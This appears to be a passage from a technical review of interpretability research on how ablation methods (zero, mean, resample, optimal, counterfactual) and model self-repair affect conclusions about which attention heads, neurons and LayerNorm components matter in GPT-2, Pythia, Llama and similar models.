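Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, went further by replacing the variable divisor in all four sizes of GPT-2 with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Replacing every divisor at once broke the model, so they treated one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model in between to let it recover. This took 300 to 800 training steps, depending on model size. On text similar to the models' original training data, the final loss was only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparable model with LayerNorm.

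In these models S/S′ is always 1, so any remaining self-repair must come from heads and MLP blocks. Baroni and colleagues also measured the error in the usual shortcut for direct effects, which uses the recorded divisor. They computed each head's direct effect this way, then again by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the divisor. The two results differed on average by 49% of the typical size of the effect in the original GPT-2 small, and by zero in the version without LayerNorm.

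Gradient-based estimates of an intervention's effect did not become more accurate, although researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for the errors in these estimates. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) identifies another source of error, which it calls attention self-repair. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. If the other positions hold similar information, the head's output hardly changes, and the gradient makes an influential position look unimportant.

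The altered models are not exact stand-ins for the originals, because they are overconfident and the largest one performs extremely badly on a small number of unusual texts. They are overconfident partly because removing LayerNorm disables the confidence neurons, a group in the last MLP block that acts through the divisor. These neurons write large vectors that change all logits by about the same amount, so they barely alter which word the model prefers. But the vectors also lengthen the stream, which increases the divisor, shrinks the gaps between the logits and makes the prediction less certain. Replacing the activation of any of three such neurons with its average raised the loss in GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version without LayerNorm. Freezing the divisor during an ablation would also hide this effect, so it removes a real function of LayerNorm along with the unwanted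 repair.

### Erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues had found erasure in whole MLP blocks, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a word's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If an experimenter ablates the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the measured self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this change in the neuron's response anti-erasure. They speak of erasure only if the neuron responds to the head, not if both respond to some third component and happen to have opposite effects.

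They tested this by ablating an attention head just before the final MLP block of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the block repaired most, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. In most cases, that neuron had lowered the correct word's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, even though the block as a whole usually raised that logit.

A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, where each MLP block has 11,008 neurons, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. But choosing the largest response on each token tends to produce large numbers. Roughly 60% of the neurons in the final blocks hardly responded, and the responses of the other 40% were mostly small and largely cancelled out, so the top few neurons can add up to more than the block's entire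 repair. The most responsive neurons also differ between prompts. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens, which rules out a small fixed group of repair neurons.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also erase. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained how one head in GPT-2 small does this. It is head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a negative name-mover. In the sentence about Mary and John, it works as follows:

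1. The name-movers write "Mary" into the stream at the last position as the likely next word.
2. Head 10.7 forms its query from that prediction. The query matches the key at the earlier "Mary", so the head attends there.
3. The head's output lowers the logit of the word it attends to.

Ablating the name-movers weakens the prediction in step 1, and the head then attends about equally to both names. It no longer suppresses "Mary" more than the other name, which offsets part of the loss. The head doesn't need to detect damage to do this, because it suppresses each name in proportion to how strongly the stream already predicts it.

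Copy suppression can also favour the right answer. When a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, the output can follow either that fact or the false statement in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, which re-examined three earlier studies of such conflicts, found that the heads promoting the true fact do so by general copy suppression.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much repair copy suppression provides. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name and divided the outcome into parts that add up exactly:

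loss in the output = direct contribution removed − R − B − N

R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

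Repair also occurs when the heads are damaged but still active. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads very coarsely. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### Less repair in larger Pythia models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models after removing a similar direct contribution from each. They repeated the ablation while holding the responding heads at their normal outputs, to see how much these heads mattered. The last three columns give the fall in the logit difference, and a negative number means it rose.

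| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | All heads free to respond | Backup heads held | Backup and copy-suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

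The three smaller models repaired slightly more than the whole loss, while the two largest repaired only about a third of it. One reason is that the largest models have less suppression to lose. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest model and by only 0.2 in the largest. Backup heads still matter in the large models, since holding their outputs fixed makes the loss worse, but their combined contribution grows little, possibly because many heads respond and partly cancel one another.

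The amount of repair evidently isn't fixed by a model's size. Gupta and colleagues found that a model of 6.9 billion parameters repaired a third of the loss, while McGrath and colleagues found 70% at almost the same size. These results don't necessarily conflict, because McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, tested factual recall and followed a single logit, while Gupta and colleagues removed heads, tested one kind of sentence and followed the difference between the logits of two names.

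### Why self-repair exists

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that language models learn to repair themselves because training may occasionally break a component by accident. A network that can survive such accidents would have an advantage during training, even without dropout. This would explain why a model uses parameters for repair although nobody removes its layers in normal use.

Rushing and Nanda favour what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which successive layers each reduce the remaining error in a provisional answer held in the residual stream. An early name-mover head would respond to a signal that a name is needed by writing the name to the stream, along with a signal that the name has been supplied. If an experimenter ablates that head, the second signal is missing, and a later head with the same ability supplies the name. Self-repair would then be a by-product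 of how the model ordinarily divides work among its layers.

Some heads behave as this account predicts. Rushing and Nanda added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to the head's own input. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added a larger multiple of the output. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the stream that the name-movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. On general text, the backups sometimes copy names without any ablation.

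Some heads instead increase their contribution when they receive their own output. Previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, though Rushing and Nanda observed this only informally. It is also hard to describe a circuit as a series of independent attempts at the same job when one head depends on a specific earlier head, as the name-movers depend on the S-inhibition heads. Iterative inference may therefore describe simple tasks that several heads can perform, but not tasks that need a chain of different steps.

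More recent evidence suggests that later layers often reverse earlier ones even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors from neighbouring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart did not. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They propose that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit.

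If a layer routinely cancels part of the previous layer's output, removing that output also removes the cancellation, which would look like repair in an ablation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented. Ahmad and colleagues also trace compensation to parts of the network that oppose each other before any ablation, but these parts are individual neurons and directions, not whole layers.

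### Judging whether a component matters

A component with a small total effect may still be important, because later components may have compensated for its removal, or removing it may have reduced the norm of the residual stream. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the model is to withstand its loss, so ranking components by total effect can place some of them far too low.

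A component with a large direct effect may still be unimportant, because later components may erase most of what it writes. Previous-token heads and confidence neurons have the opposite pattern. They add almost nothing directly to the answer's relative score, yet the model's predictions get worse without them. Comparing a component's direct effect with the effect of ablating it, and checking which later components change after the ablation, gives a much better idea of what the component does.

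Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair manageable for researchers who only want to decide which heads belong in a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so one of them may still stand out even if repair reduces its apparent effect by 70%. The risk of misjudging a head is greatest for heads near the cut-off and for tasks where repair is nearly complete. They recommend avoiding zero ablation because it changes the length of the residual stream most. They also recommend either freezing LayerNorm or using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes and leaves the rest of the model closer to its normal state.

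## Six ways to ablate the same components of GPT-2 small

A replacement value can disturb more than the length of the residual stream. Li and Janson ablated every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small in six ways, on the task with Mary and John. Zeroing a component typically did nine times as much damage as the mildest method. The components and prompts were the same for all six methods, so the difference came from the replacement values.

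### Deletion and spoofing

An ablation can harm a model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. The value that replaces a component's output may lead the model to process the prompt as if it were a different one. It may also conflict with other components' outputs and put later layers into a state that did not occur in training. An experimenter who wants to know how much a component's information matters needs to isolate the deletion effect.

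Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, in which one component carries all the information about which input is present. Normally the classifier puts all its probability on the right label. If the component's information disappeared and the rest of the network responded sensibly, the classifier would give each label 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. An experimenter could instead replace the component's value with the one it produces on the other input. That removes the same information but also gives the rest of the network false information, so the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

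A vector of zeros can also spoof, because a network may encode "no information" as some non-zero vector, and later layers will then not treat zeros as missing information. Arora, in *The Hittite problem*, compares the researcher to a spy who can tamper with a foreign government's encrypted messages but cannot read them. Erasing a message may only confuse the officials who expected it.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation is partial, because the experimenter makes the matched prompt from the original and keeps most of its words. Adding random noise to a component's output is also partial, because the sum still includes the original output.

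### Why no total ablation beats the best constant

Let g(a) be the average loss over the task's prompts when the component always outputs a:

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the intact model's prediction on prompt X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component set to a, and L is the loss that compares them. Let a\* be the value at which g is smallest, which is the constant that optimal ablation inserts. The proof that no total ablation has a lower average loss takes three steps:

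1. Any total ablation draws its replacement A from some distribution, independently of the prompt. For zero and mean ablation, that distribution contains a single value.
2. Because of the independence, the prompts that receive a particular value a are a fair sample of all prompts, so their average loss is g(a). The average loss of the whole ablation is therefore the average of g(A) over the draws.
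3. Each g(A) is at least g(a\*), so their average is too.

The second step fails for counterfactual ablation because the replacement may happen to suit the prompt it came from. So a counterfactual replacement could in principle do less damage than the best constant.

Relating the inequality to importance requires a further argument. Every total ablation removes all of the component's information about the prompt, so if zeroing increases the loss more than inserting a\* does, Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing. They don't claim that a\* is free of spoofing, since a component may always convey strong and exact information about the input, in which case no available value is neutral.

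### Three components worked out by hand

Suppose a component writes a number h, which is 4 or 6 equally often, and a later component computes 3(h − 5). The output is −3 or 3. Inserting a constant a changes it by 3(a − h), so the mean squared change is

g(a) = 9(a − 5)² + 9

Zeroing the component gives 9 × 25 + 9 = 234. Inserting the mean, 5, gives 9. Resampling inserts 4 or 6, and g is 18 at both. No constant gives a lower result than the mean, so 9 is the effect of losing the information. The other 225 in the result for zero arises because zero is far from the values that the later component normally receives. Resampling gives twice the result for the mean because half of the draws insert the wrong number, which shifts the output by 6.

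The mean works best here because the later component is linear. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement when the output depends linearly on the ablated component, the slope is unrelated to that component's value, and the loss is a squared distance. Without linearity, the mean can be arbitrarily bad.

If a component writes −1 or 1 equally often and a later component squares that value, the output is always 1. The mean is 0, a value the first component never writes, so mean ablation and zero ablation both change the output to 0. This registers as damage, even though the output never depended on which of the two values the component wrote. Resampling and the best constant, which can be either −1 or 1, both leave the output at 1.

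In a third case, the component always writes 10 and the later component passes that number on. The table gives the mean squared change in all three cases.

| Component writes | Later component computes | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 6 | 3(h − 5) | 234 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| −1 or 1 | h² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 10 | h | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the output comes entirely from the ablated component, but only zeroing the component shows this. Whether the component counts as important depends on the claim being tested, because it determines the output's value but carries no information about the input.

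### The measurements on 156 components

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time. They measured the loss as the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. Their sixth method, counterfactual mean ablation, replaces a component's output with its average over matched prompts. Wang and colleagues had used this method earlier, averaging over prompts with three different names.

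Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so an average taken there could come from a single prompt and identify it. Li and Janson therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. For optimal ablation, they started each constant at the mean and improved it by gradient descent. They fitted each head's constant in the head's own 64-number result vector, so the constant can't write to parts of the residual stream that the head can't reach.

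| Method | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson's argument implies that spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the typical component's loss under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation. The optimal and counterfactual gaps are close for the median component, but their averages are far apart, so a minority of components must have much larger gaps under counterfactual replacement.

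The methods rank the components differently, so they differ in more than scale. Overstating every component's importance by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. Zero ablation's importance ranking correlates least with that of counterfactual ablation, and optimal ablation's correlates most.

That comparison supports optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard. Li and Janson chose it because a matched prompt gives a replacement value that mostly fits the rest of the run, which limits spoofing. Still, agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, and these figures come from one task in one small model.

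They also used a fitted constant in an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The usual procedure adds noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores one part of the model to see how much of the answer's probability returns. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3%, and replacing the subject's embeddings with the fitted constant reduced it to 8.7%.

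The constant also showed more clearly where the information matters. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. In groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson chose each constant to make the restored run as accurate as possible, which favours high recovery, so their choice can't explain why recovery in the middle layers was lower than with noise.

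### The case for resampling

When the strongest advocates of resampling say that a component doesn't matter, they mean that its value on a given input doesn't matter, though its usual range of values may. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) points out that an experimenter could test the claim "this module's activations are literally unused" by inserting enormous numbers. Doing so would wreck almost any model. Resampling tests the more useful claim by inserting the component's output from a randomly chosen input, which keeps the range of values but breaks the link to the current input.

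Causal scrubbing extends the idea from single components to whole explanations. The researcher writes a hypothesis as a diagram of simple computations and states which part of the model performs each one. The hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable. The procedure swaps all of these at random, working backwards from the output.

In one example, the input contains three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A of the model checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, part D computes whether either check succeeded, and part C is irrelevant. The experimenter may replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's activation may come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay the same. An ordinary resample ablation is the special case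 in which the hypothesis is only that one component is irrelevant.

If the hypothesis is that several parts are irrelevant, the experimenter can take all their replacements from one input or draw a separate input for each. Separate draws also destroy the correlations between the parts, so they test a more specific claim. By default, Redwood Research uses one shared input for all the irrelevant parts that feed the same later component.

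The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* objects that zero and mean ablation can both insert values that never occur and shift a model's output in an arbitrary direction. For example, suppose a model predicts a quantity, and replacing some module's output with its mean happens to make the predictions larger. The module will then look helpful on data where the model already guesses too high and harmful on data where it guesses too low, even if it is irrelevant to both.

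The third objection concerns a model trained with dropout that normally uses modules M1 and M2. If dropout switches off M2, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Zeroing M2 therefore does little damage, which makes M2 seem irrelevant. Resampling M2 does much more damage, because M2 still appears to be working and the model relies on its wrong output.

This example shows where advocates of resampling mainly disagree with Li and Janson. Under Li and Janson's definitions, the extra damage from resampling M2 is spoofing, and a fair measure of M2's importance should exclude it. Advocates of resampling take the same damage as evidence that the model normally uses M2's output. Li and Janson are measuring how well the model could do without the component, while advocates of resampling are measuring how much the model relies on what the component currently writes. These quantities can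 differ greatly when a component has backups, as the name-movers in GPT-2 small do.

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so a false hypothesis may pass if the swaps improve the predictions on some inputs and worsen them on others, because the average may stay the same. Li and Janson's measure avoids this by counting any departure from the intact model's predictions as a loss. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends averages because some of a model's behaviour is noise. Matching every prediction would require explaining even the arbitrary outputs of an untrained network.

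### The case for matched prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend counterfactual replacement because it lets an experimenter vary one fact and hold the others fixed. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" carries several pieces of information: it is in English, it concerns a particular landmark, and it is about a location. Zeroing a component can harm the answer if it handles any of these. Replacing the component's output with its output on "The Louvre is in" tests only whether it handles the landmark. Using its output on an Italian version of the original prompt tests whether it handles the language.

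The same precision can also hide components. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the parts of the model that distinguish the two people. It misses any part that recognises a political leader or establishes that the answer is a country, because that part produces the same output for both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend trying several kinds of matched prompt. They regard mean ablation as only "slightly more principled" than zeroing.

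Matched prompts are easy to find for artificial tasks but hard to find for most others. The two prompts should have the same words at nearly all positions, because a component's output at one position depends on the words around it. Li and Janson illustrate the problem by studying the word "not" with the prompts "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it, so the replacement inserts information about "a" at the position of "city". Swapping two steps in a set of directions causes the same problem, as does misspelling a word, which splits it into a different number of tokens.

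It isn't clear what a matched prompt would be for broad abilities such as writing grammatically. A constant can be the same at every position, so an experimenter can use it on ordinary text.

### The case for zero

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, defend zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test. They split the output of head h at position t into two parts:

aₕ,ₜ(x) = μₕ,ₜ + δₕ,ₜ(x)

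The first part is the head's average output, and the second is its deviation from that average on prompt x. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zeroing removes both. Zeroing is therefore suited to testing what happens when a group of heads is switched off entirely, as when an engineer deletes heads to make a model smaller.

They studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. They looked for heads that this training had made active and compared them with heads active only in the original model. A suitable average was hard to define because mathematical problems differ in length, subject and stage of reasoning. In a pilot on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, they replaced the outputs of five heads from each group with averages. The score fell from about 60 to about 50 for each group.

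Zeroing separated the groups better than averaging did, which was one reason for choosing it. But averaging may have failed to separate them because both groups carry similar amounts of prompt-specific information. The separation under zeroing was also uneven. In the main experiments, removing the new reasoning heads lowered the AMC score from 66.2 to 59.0, while removing the original model's heads lowered it further, to 53.0. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, removing the reasoning heads lowered the score by 3.4 points, about one problem in 30, and removing the others did not lower it. Park and colleagues interpret a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

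### Constants that later layers need

A head's average output can matter a great deal. Attention heads often put most of their weight on the first token of a text when no other token stands out. Later tokens can't influence that position, so if every text starts with the same marker, as is common, the residual stream there is always the same. A head that attends only to this marker therefore writes the same vector for every text. Replacing its output with the average changes nothing, while zeroing it removes the whole vector. Li and Janson treat the first position as part of the model's structure, and they left its outputs in place when they zeroed components at other positions.

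Bair and colleagues found a likely example in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where one head attends overwhelmingly to the first token. Zeroing it lowered the model's programming scores by an average of 47 points and its scores on general tests by 13. They suggest the head may help later heads focus on the start of the text. If the head's output is nearly constant, replacing it with its average should do much less harm, but they only tried zeroing it.

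Large language models also have a few entries in the residual stream, called massive activations, that are far larger than the rest. They occur mostly at the first token and hardly change with the text, so they carry almost no information about it. Because later layers use them as a fixed offset, zeroing them can ruin a model that works normally when they are replaced with their average values. An experimenter who only tried zeroing might wrongly conclude that these entries carry vital information about the text.

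### Off-distribution states

Researchers often explain such failures by saying that the ablation took the model off-distribution. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* illustrates this with a module that writes points in a plane, where the origin and the average point may both be far from any point the module actually writes. The component that writes −1 or 1 has the same problem in one dimension.

The term "off-distribution" is of limited use for choosing between methods, though, because nearly every ablation, including resampling a single component, produces a combination of values that would practically never arise in a normal run. Li and Janson observe that the values inside a network almost completely determine one another. A neuron's value can usually be worked out from the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone makes the combination unusual even if the new value is ordinary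 by itself.

An abnormal combination of values counts as spoofing only if later layers respond to the new value differently than they would to the old one. Spoofing can also happen when the combination is normal. If an experimenter replaces everything the model represents about Mary with what it would represent about Susan, the values may all be consistent with each other, but the model will answer a question about Susan instead of the one about Mary.

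When a network is trained with dropout, its later layers learn to treat zero as a missing value, and Li and Janson accept that zeroing would then measure deletion accurately. But retraining gives a different model from the one under study, and dropout favors networks that spread each job over many components, which makes them harder to interpret. Ordinary dropout also zeroes scattered individual values, so an entire head is rarely at zero during training.

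### What a fitted constant can hide

Optimal ablation takes more computation than the simpler methods and adds new sources of error. There is no formula for the best constant, so an experimenter has to run gradient descent for each component and repeat it for each task. The result overstates the component's importance if the search stops short of the minimum, and may understate it if the experimenter fits and tests the constant on the same few prompts.

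Optimal ablation can also hide the rest of the model's reliance on a constant. In the second worked example, the later component needs an input of size 1. The search finds such a value, so the reported loss is zero. Mean ablation hides fixed contributions too, but only optimal ablation searches for a value that keeps the rest of the model working. A low optimal gap therefore shows that a constant can replace the component on this set of prompts, but not whether the model would work with nothing in its place.

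A related objection is that the constant may activate dormant parts of the model. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility for circuits, but doubt that a model would have many spare mechanisms for a complex task, since they would waste capacity. Their own test case gives some reason for caution, because GPT-2 small has backups for its name-movers on the task they studied. A constant that activates these backups would make a name-mover look dispensable.

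One extension makes the constants more informative. Instead of one constant, the experimenter fits k of them and uses whichever works best on each prompt:

minimise E[minⱼ L(M(X, aⱼ), Y)]

Here Y is the correct answer. If a few constants reproduce the model's performance, the component may only need to signal to later layers which of a few cases applies. For the component that writes 4 or 6, two constants are enough to remove all error. This is not a total ablation, because the choice of constant depends on the prompt.

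### Where the choice changes the result

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared replacement values in four models. They chose individual entries of the heads' result vectors at random and replaced them all at once, then repeated this with larger shares of the entries. The replacement values were zero, the mean, the "peak" (the value an entry takes most often) and values recorded on random input. This input was random characters, random tokens or generated text for the language models, and random pixels for the image classifier.

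The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the models with half of the entries replaced. The last row shows the range over the different kinds of random input.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B (language) | RoBERTa Large (language) | ViT Base (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Random input | 17.9 to 27.0 | 16.1 to 24.8 | 39.3 |

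Most entries vary symmetrically around zero, so zero, the mean and the peak were close together. The ranking of the methods also depended on how many entries the experimenters replaced. When they replaced 90% of RoBERTa's entries, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss.

The poor results for random input are only weak evidence against the kind of resampling Redwood Research recommends, which takes its values from the task's own inputs, not from noise. Unlike the zero and mean vectors, the peak vector depends on which axes are used for a head's result vector, which is a problem because the choice of axes is arbitrary.

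Sometimes the choice of replacement determines whether an ablation has a large effect. A small experiment from 2026 used a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. One learned feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. On 2,000 artificial sequences containing a repetition, zeroing head 3 of that layer (L12H3) reduced the feature's activation by 57%, which made the head look like the feature's main source. Replacing the head's output with its average (mean ablation) instead raised the activation by 7%. No head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14% under mean ablation.

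These percentages come from a single run, and neither is enough to establish what the head does. The feature may depend on the head's average output as a fixed offset, or the zeros may have disturbed the network in some other way. Mean ablation may also have removed too little, since the average came from sequences that all contained a repetition and may have kept part of the repetition signal. A second feature fell by about 30% under both methods when the experimenter ablated head 6, which makes the link between that head and that feature more credible.

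Large effects can also persist when the ablation method changes. Bair and colleagues removed the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that their search had linked to mathematics. Setting the heads' outputs to zero lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 percentage points, and replacing them with their averages lowered it by 36.3. On simple arithmetic, accuracy fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points. Scores on general tests fell by 1.0 point with either method. The differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between runs.

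Most of the damage on mathematics must therefore come from losing the part of these heads' outputs that varies, because mean ablation leaves the fixed part in place. The test is slightly biased because Bair and colleagues found the heads by zeroing them. A search using mean ablation might have picked a different set of five, and it would have missed any head that matters only for its constant output.

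## True-or-false neurons in four models: compensation present before ablation

The choice of replacement value also affects how much later components seem to compensate for an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues place zeros, means and resampled values on a single scale, then measure how later parts of a model respond as the values of one or two neurons move along it. They conclude that this apparent compensation, known as self-repair, is mostly a misreading. On their account, the later components were already counteracting the ablated one, and the ablation only leaves them less to counteract.

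### The task and the neurons behind the verdict

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt contained a factual statement and asked whether it was true or false. The researchers paired every true statement with a false one by changing only the answer, so "The Colosseum is in Rome" might become "The Colosseum is in Madrid". For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of several spellings of the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one, at the position where the model answers.

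The researchers looked for relevant parts among single neurons and singular directions. They multiplied each direction's output vector by the unembedding matrix to find the words it promotes most and the words it suppresses most. They kept 97 directions for which either list included words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", in any language. These lists describe a direction's output, but only an intervention can show whether the model's verdict depends on that direction.

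In each model, the verdict depends heavily on one or two of several hundred thousand neurons, called the core. Llama has one core neuron, in layer 18, and the other models have two each. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the verdict margin by 52.7% in Llama, 53.9% in Gemma, 54.9% in Qwen and 56.6% in Mistral. This swap both removes evidence for the right verdict and inserts evidence for the wrong one. If the margin falls linearly, removing the evidence alone would reduce it by only about half as much. Even after the full swap, the average margin still favoured the right verdict in all four models.

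### The dose axis

Suppose a core neuron has activation a on a prompt and a′ on its partner. The midpoint m and the contrast Δ are

m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

and a replacement value v corresponds to the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which favours neither verdict. If the activation is 6 on the prompt and 2 on the partner, then m = 4 and Δ = −4. On the partner prompt the two activations are swapped, so Δ = 4.

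| Replacement value v | Dose on the prompt (activation 6) | Dose on its partner (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Zeroing this neuron reverses its signal on the first prompt, leaving it stronger than the original, and doubles it on the partner prompt, so the signal is not removed in either case. A negative dose, as on the first prompt, is a form of spoofing because it gives later layers evidence for the wrong verdict.

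Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose can be far from 0 for a particular pair. If the pair's activations are 4.1 and 3.9 and the overall mean is 4.5, the dose is 5. The largest dose that Ahmad and colleagues found under mean ablation was 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set is close to a coin flip between doses of 1 and −1, because the random donor is either a statement of the same kind or one of the opposite kind. With all three methods, the data determine the dose, which differs from prompt to prompt.

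### Measuring a later component inside the altered model

To see how a later direction r responds, the experimenter needs a second intervention while the first is still in place:

1. Set the core to dose λ on the prompt and record the verdict margin.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner prompt and record the activation of r there.
3. Go back to the first prompt, keep the core at dose λ, overwrite r with the recorded activation and record the margin again.
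4. Subtract the second margin from the first. The result is E, the contribution of r at that dose.

In the example, a dose of 0.5 sets the core to 5 on the prompt and 3 on the partner. E is positive when r supports the right verdict in the altered model and negative when r opposes it. The core is altered equally in both margins, so its lost contribution cancels out. Anything that r writes identically on both prompts also does not affect the comparison.

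Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions roughly follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what r contributes at dose 0, using information that reaches it by other routes. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal affects the verdict through r. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal, and one with a positive slope a relay, because it reinforces it.

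A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral that promotes the word "false" has an own term of about −0.4 and a slope of about −0.4. The line therefore predicts contributions of −0.8 in the ordinary run, −0.4 at the neutral dose and 0 at full reversal. On true statements, the measured contributions were −0.77 in the ordinary run and 0.02 at full reversal. Removing the core's signal would raise this neuron's contribution by about 0.4 logits, and an experimenter might count that as repair even though the neuron would still be pushing against the right verdict. Past full reversal, the contribution becomes clearly positive because the core pushes strongly towards the wrong verdict and the neuron still pushes against the core.

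### How well the line fits

Of the 97 directions, 81 come after a core neuron and can respond to it. For 68 of these, the slope differed reliably from zero, with 52 opposing the core's signal and 16 reinforcing it. The researchers tested only the slope here, so the 68 responses may not all be linear. The ratio of 52 to 16 depends on how the researchers chose the directions, and components without readable true-or-false labels might divide differently.

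They fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance at these new doses. The fit uses separate terms for true and false statements. With a single term for both, it predicted Mistral's new measurements worse than a plain average would have.

The new doses lie between the old ones, so almost any smooth curve would predict their effects well. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a parabola through the three original points gave about a sixth. The responses are therefore slightly curved, though adding a curved term barely changed the slopes. Most responses level off beyond full reversal, so the line no longer applies there.

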